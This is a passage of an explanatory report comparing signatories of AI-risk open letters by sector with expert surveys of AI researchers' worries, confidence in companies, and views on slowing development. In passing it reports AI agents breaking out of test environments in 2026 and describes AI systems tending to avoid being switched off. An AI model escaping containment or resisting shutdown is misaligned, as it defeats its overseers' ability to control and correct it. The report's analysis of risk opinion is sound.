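Only 6% of the extinction statement's signatories at four large companies had also signed the pause letter, compared with 31% of its other signatories, the sharpest contrast on the 2023 lists. The shares are much closer for the Red Lines call. Its individual list includes at least 34 of the roughly 390 academics on the later version of the extinction statement (9%) and at least 11 of the 136 people listed there at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (8%).

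The difference has almost disappeared. With only 11 company names, one more or fewer changes the percentage by almost a point, and some people from both groups may be on the prominent list. But a gap as large as 31% to 6% would still be clear in numbers this small. Company staff who had signed one warning were about as likely as academics to sign another when it asked governments to ban certain uses of AI, but much less likely when it asked labs to stop work. This suggests that the demand to stop work kept many of them from signing the pause letter, whether because they disagreed with it or because signing would have embarrassed them at work.

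Some of these company signatures come from people who sign often, like the economists who signed many petitions. The three DeepMind researchers who had signed both 2023 texts, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, also signed the Red Lines call. Krakovna and OpenAI's Leo Gao also signed the pacing letter. At least eight of the 29 lab employees on the Red Lines list had signed the extinction statement, so up to 21 were new. Adding the two lists together would count at least eight people twice and overstate the number of concerned employees.

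A later signature can also help explain an earlier one. Moshe Vardi and Alan Winfield both signed the pause letter and later the Red Lines call, which asks governments to set limits. Their second choice fits the reasons they gave in 2023 for signing the pause letter. Vardi did not want to leave AI to the free market, and Winfield mainly wanted to reach regulators.

#### Changed jobs

Some apparent changes between sectors happened because signatories changed jobs. Anca Dragan signed the extinction statement as a Berkeley professor. She was head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind when she signed the pacing letter, according to Fortune (2026). Dawn Song also signed the first as a Berkeley professor, and signed the second as a vice-president at Meta. A comparison of sector totals would show each of them as one fewer academic signatory and one more company signatory.

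Meta went from no signatories on the extinction statement at launch to 62 on the pacing letter. Song, one of the most senior of the 62, was already worried before she moved to Meta. Her case can't explain the other 61, but it shows that a company can gain signatories by hiring people who already have these concerns.

Some signatories also changed affiliation between statements. The extinction statement lists John Schulman as an OpenAI co-founder, and akrolsmir's saved copy of the pacing letter lists him as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Kumar signed the Red Lines call as a former DeepMind researcher, so he no longer counts toward DeepMind's total. Robert O'Callahan signed the pause letter as a Google engineer and the Red Lines call as a DeepMind engineer, so his category changed even though he stayed at Google.

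#### Missing invitations and practical objections

A missing name is weaker evidence on some of these lists than on others. A DeepMind researcher who had never led AAAI could not have signed its letter. BCS circulated its letter mainly in Britain, so few Americans may have seen it before publication. The superintelligence statement was open to everyone and widely reported, so the heads of large AI labs had almost certainly heard of it by November 2025. But the press release does not mention whom the institute had approached in advance, and famous people often sign because someone asks them personally.

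Even someone who knew about the superintelligence statement and shared its main concern might not have signed it. Mustafa Suleyman signed the extinction statement but was not among the superintelligence statement's signatories at its launch. By then he ran Microsoft's AI division, though he was still warning publicly about uncontrolled AI a month later. He may have objected to the word "prohibition", thought signing didn't suit his job, or never been invited. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Dean Ball and others objected that the statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work in practice.

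## Do surveys find the same differences between sectors?

Unlike a list of signatories, a survey starts from a defined group, such as the authors at certain conferences, and includes the answers of people who disagree. The one clear difference between sectors in recent surveys is that AI experts at universities trust companies much less than those at companies do. The surveys give little evidence that university researchers worry more about catastrophe than those at companies do, and none report results for individual frontier labs.

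### Whom the surveys asked

The best evidence on sectors comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025. Pew invited people living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences. At University College London (UCL), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mostly surveyed authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

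The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the results of the fourth survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the main figures.

| Survey | People invited | When they answered | Number emailed | Answers analysed | Response rate | Results by sector |
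|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US-based authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | August to October 2024 | 7,933 | 1,013 | 13% | confidence in companies and government |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | authors of AI papers posted from 2020 to early 2024 | June and July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 5% | several questions |
| Field | mostly NeurIPS authors, plus doctoral students and safety researchers | before February 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | nine statements about AI |
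| AI Impacts' fourth survey, as reported by Portfolio | authors at six leading AI venues in 2023 | December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | none reported |

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The table includes only the 5,318 people who finished it. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses, then removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

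AI experts are hard to survey. Pew sent its first 600 invitations in August and received very few completed surveys. Its researchers then waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and, after a small experiment, offered everyone a $25 gift card.

### University experts trust companies less

Pew asked how much confidence the experts had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% at private companies. Even if only 100 of the 1,013 respondents worked for companies, a gap of 21 percentage points would very rarely arise by chance.

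Experts at universities trusted companies less than experts at companies did, but the two groups had similar views of the government. When Pew asked how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively, 53% of all the experts had little or no confidence, and the answers differed little between the groups.

This fits the 2023 signatures. Among people who signed the extinction statement, staff of four large technology companies were much less likely than the others to have signed the pause letter. Someone who trusts companies to be careful has less reason to ask them to pause. But Pew asked about all US companies that develop or use AI, and an expert could distrust most of them and still oppose a pause.

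Pew's choice of conferences may have widened the gap. Its list includes two academic meetings on AI ethics and fairness, which probably attract researchers who study the harm companies do. It also includes trade events such as the AI Summit New York and the AI in Finance Summit, so many of the company experts may sell AI products or use them at a bank. Safety researchers at frontier labs might answer quite differently from either group, but Pew did not report on them separately.

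O'Donovan and colleagues similarly found that researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. On some other questions the sectors were close. For example, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work, a difference that was not statistically significant.

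### Do academics worry more about catastrophe?

Field asked academics, people in industry and AI safety researchers how far they agreed with nine statements. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
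|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

People in industry were slightly more dismissive of catastrophic risk than academics on the first two statements and slightly less dismissive on the last two. None of these differences is reliable, because the industry group was tiny. Field's percentages are consistent with 86 people having given their occupation, including 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. With so few people in industry, the 0.3-point gap on the first statement could easily be chance.

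The 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, which people join because they already take such risks seriously, so their greater worry is unsurprising.

If the same is true at the labs, a lab with many safety researchers could have more signatories than others even if its other employees were no more worried than their counterparts at rival labs. None of these surveys can test this for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

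Field suggests that many researchers are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. About 63% of the sample had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to do the same things along the way, such as avoid being switched off. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, so the survey can't show that reading about it makes people worry. Field also gave participants a short text about AI, usually a warning about its risks, and their opinions barely changed.

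#### The larger UCL survey

The UCL survey is a better test of sector differences because it had many more respondents. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% in industry or government. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories.

Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to name hype (7% versus 4%) and job losses (9% versus 7%), and less likely to mention damage to the environment. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report a sector difference for existential risk, which 3.4% of all respondents named. If they tested for one, a gap of about 1.5 percentage points would have been statistically significant. Company and university researchers therefore probably named it at similar rates, though a one-point gap could have gone undetected.

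The difference was larger between people with different expectations about AGI. Of those who thought it was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. People who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, though those who said so may not be the same people who named those risks. Similarly, the heads of three frontier labs signed the 2023 extinction statement while continuing to develop AI.

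### How much does the wording matter?

Depending on the question, the share of AI researchers who seem worried about an extreme outcome ranges from 3% to 77%.

| What the researchers asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What one thing worries you most? | 3% named existential risk | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| How concerning is a powerful AI with badly set goals? | 46% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern | Portfolio, on AI Impacts' fourth survey |
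| How likely is extinction or a similar loss of human power? | 51% gave a chance of at least 10% | Portfolio, on AI Impacts' fourth survey |
| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed | Field |

These results come from different samples, but they don't necessarily conflict. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as their main worry, because misinformation is already doing harm. When AI Impacts let people rate many scenarios, 83% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for AI with badly set goals.

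In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the UCL question allowed people to name only one main worry. The survey also had separate categories for related fears about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4%, since one answer could belong to several categories. That is still a minority, but nobody asked the other respondents whether they also thought extinction was possible.

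O'Donovan and colleagues, who describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk, argue that its surveys treat researchers as forecasters with special access to the future and hide how uncertain they are. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

Answers to an open question about researchers' main worry are good evidence of their priorities, and they count against the claim that AI researchers mainly fear extinction. The probability question is closer to the extinction statement, whose signatories only had to think that the risk deserved a high priority. Neither survey asked whether respondents agreed with the statement itself.

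Field's results also show how much one person's answers can vary with the wording. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. These people would be hard to classify as worried or unworried, and some might well sign a short warning.

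#### Averages, medians and three versions of one question

AI Impacts' main question is how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is higher because a few people gave very high numbers.

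Reports that confuse the median with the mean can be badly wrong. IFLScience called the 2023 median of 5% the mean, which understated the actual mean by more than two-thirds.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace and colleagues, presents the full results. Respondents saw different versions of the extinction question, one of which covered only the next 100 years. Between 41% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the version. A separate question asked how good or bad it would be for humans if machines could outperform them at every task, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" result such as extinction. Wording alone could therefore change a headline from "over a third of AI researchers" to "half".

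In the fourth survey, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers. The mean is therefore probably a better guide to how much opinion changed.

Wording has an even larger effect on predictions of when AI will reach certain levels. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, and the researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

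Many researchers also hold views that a yes-or-no question would not capture. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who grouped respondents by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were mainly positive and 10% were sceptical. Someone in the largest group could sincerely sign both a warning about extinction and a letter praising open AI models, as at least two people did in 2023.

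### Do researchers want to slow down?

In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a slower pace, and 29% said the current pace. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% in the 2023 survey to 9% in the 2024 survey.

The 34% who wanted a slower pace were not a tiny minority, but the figure is poor support for any claim that AI researchers in general wanted a pause. Wanting a slower pace is a weaker position than supporting a six-month pause, so the 34% probably includes many people who would have refused to sign the pause letter.

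More recent polls suggest support for slowing down may have grown. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published AI research in an online poll from 1 to 9 October 2026, after a summer when AI agents had broken out of test environments. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, nearly 40% thought developers of the most advanced systems should slow down. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so support may not have changed since 2024.

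Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure may come from the Cybernews poll, with respondents who wanted a complete stop included. If so, at least a tenth of respondents wanted a complete stop.

AI Impacts' results on pace, as Portfolio reports them, don't separate universities from companies, and neither do these accounts of newer polls. Field asked when people should build AGI and compared the answers by occupation. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry gave more varied answers. Field found little agreement within or between the groups. The survey included only about 14 people from industry, so it provides almost no evidence about whether company researchers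 would oppose a pause.

### Surveys that reach people at frontier labs

These surveys have trouble reaching staff at frontier AI companies, whose opinions matter most for comparing labs. AI Impacts invites researchers who publish at leading conferences and in one leading journal. The AI Impacts team thinks its survey probably underrepresents frontier-company staff because their employers have published less and less in those places. O'Donovan and colleagues say researchers' opinions may become harder to collect as companies take over more AI research and become more secretive.

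One older survey invited lab staff directly. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 50 statements about what labs should do to 92 leading experts at labs, universities and civil society groups. They received 51 responses, a rate of 55%, far higher than in the large surveys. For each of five measures, 98% agreed that labs should adopt it:

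- assessing a model's risks before release
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- letting outsiders audit it
- restricting how people use it
- "red teaming", or deliberately trying to make it misbehave

If all 51 people answered, 98% means all but one agreed with each measure, so lab staff and academics in this sample can't have differed much on whether labs should adopt them. Similarly, academics and company staff who had signed the extinction statement signed the 2025 Red Lines call at nearly the same rate. People in both sectors seem able to agree on limits and checks that would let the labs keep working.

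But Schuett and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and chose whom to invite. The experts they regarded as leading were probably more supportive of safety measures than the average lab engineer. The result is good evidence that specialists from different sectors could agree, but weak evidence of what everyone else at the labs thought.

The interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) most closely match the concern behind the pacing letter of July 2026. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for their own use. In the Cybernews poll, 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to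 humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. So the worry exists well beyond the letter's signatories. But 25 interviews can't show how common it is, and Playtech's figures don't separate lab staff from other researchers.

### Surveys also depend on who answers

Surveys also have a form of self-selection, called nonresponse bias, because people decide whether to answer. In the four large surveys above, 87% to 95% of the people invited did not respond.

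Critics disagree about which way this distorts the results. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had objected to how the pause letter used her work, ignored an invitation to an AI Impacts survey. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the people who did respond were more junior, or keen to make their views known. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the two main AI ethics conferences, which Pew later included. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests the opposite, that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The 2026 review does not settle how large either effect is.

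Self-selection can strongly affect a survey's results, as an audience at Harvard University illustrates. Before a public event on existential risk from AI, attendees answered a slightly changed version of AI Impacts' question. Their median estimate was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Self-selection isn't the only explanation for the gap, because the audience also answered more than two years later and came from a different population. But a survey that attracted respondents the way a talk attracts an audience would be nearly useless for estimating what a profession thinks.

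Some expert surveys come close to having a known response rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 272 experts. Its researchers invited 826 people from a database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 came through a public form and the researchers' professional networks. As with the pause letter, nobody knows how many people saw those requests, so the response rate for this group can't be calculated.

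#### How much better is a survey than a list?

A survey with a low response rate gives hardly more certainty than a list of signatories if nothing is known about the people who did not answer. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for its fourth survey. About 760 respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster a chance of at least 10%, and about 730 gave it less. The share of everyone invited who would have given at least 10% could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 96%.

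The advantage of a survey is that people on both sides have a way to be counted. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is zero can't express that by signing the extinction statement, but can type "0" in a survey. If people on both sides are equally likely to respond, the survey gives the right share even when few of them do. If they are not, one can calculate how much the result changes:

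> true share = *r* ÷ (*r* + *k* × (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the share of respondents who hold the opinion, and *k* is the response rate among people who hold it divided by the rate among people who don't. If researchers who gave at least 10% were twice as likely as others to answer, the true share would be 34% rather than 51%. If they were half as likely, it would be 68%. These errors are large, but much smaller than the range for a list of signatories.

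Comparisons between sectors are even more reliable if the bias is similar in both. The next table applies the formula to Pew's results on people with little or no confidence in companies.

| If the experts who distrusted companies were... | University experts | Company experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| as likely to answer as the others | 60% | 39% | 21 points |
| twice as likely, in both sectors | 43% | 24% | 19 points |
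| half as likely, in both sectors | 75% | 56% | 19 points |
| twice as likely, at universities only | 43% | 39% | 4 points |

A bias could remove the gap only if it affected one sector much more than the other. Distrustful academics would have had to be about 2.3 times as likely to answer as trusting ones, with no such difference at companies. This is possible, but nothing in Pew's method makes it likely, and the gift card should have brought in some people without strong opinions.

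### The signatures beside the surveys

People have drawn each claim below from the signature lists, or easily could. "Missing" means that no survey discussed here has a reported result that tests the claim.

| Claim drawn from signatures | Survey evidence | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously | About half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, but 3% named existential risk as their main worry | Yes, though the share depends on the question |
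| Most AI researchers think AI will probably cause extinction | The median estimate in AI Impacts' fourth survey was 10% | No |
| Most AI researchers want a pause | In December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace and 34% a faster one; Sandle reports a majority for slowing or stopping in 2026 | Not in 2024; uncertain since then |
| Academics are more willing than company staff to restrain AI companies | 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in companies, according to Pew Research Center | Yes, indirectly; a direct question about a pause is missing |
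| Academics fear catastrophe more than company researchers do | Field found small, inconsistent differences, and O’Donovan and colleagues report none for existential risk | Little sign of it |
| Lab staff and academics can agree on specific safety measures | 98% of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported each of five measures | Yes, among invited specialists |
| Many people at frontier labs fear the automation of AI research | 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues considered it a severe and urgent risk | Missing for lab staff as a group |
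| Anthropic's staff are more worried than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's | No results for individual labs | Missing |
| Meta's researchers were less worried than those at other labs in 2023 | No results for individual companies | Missing |
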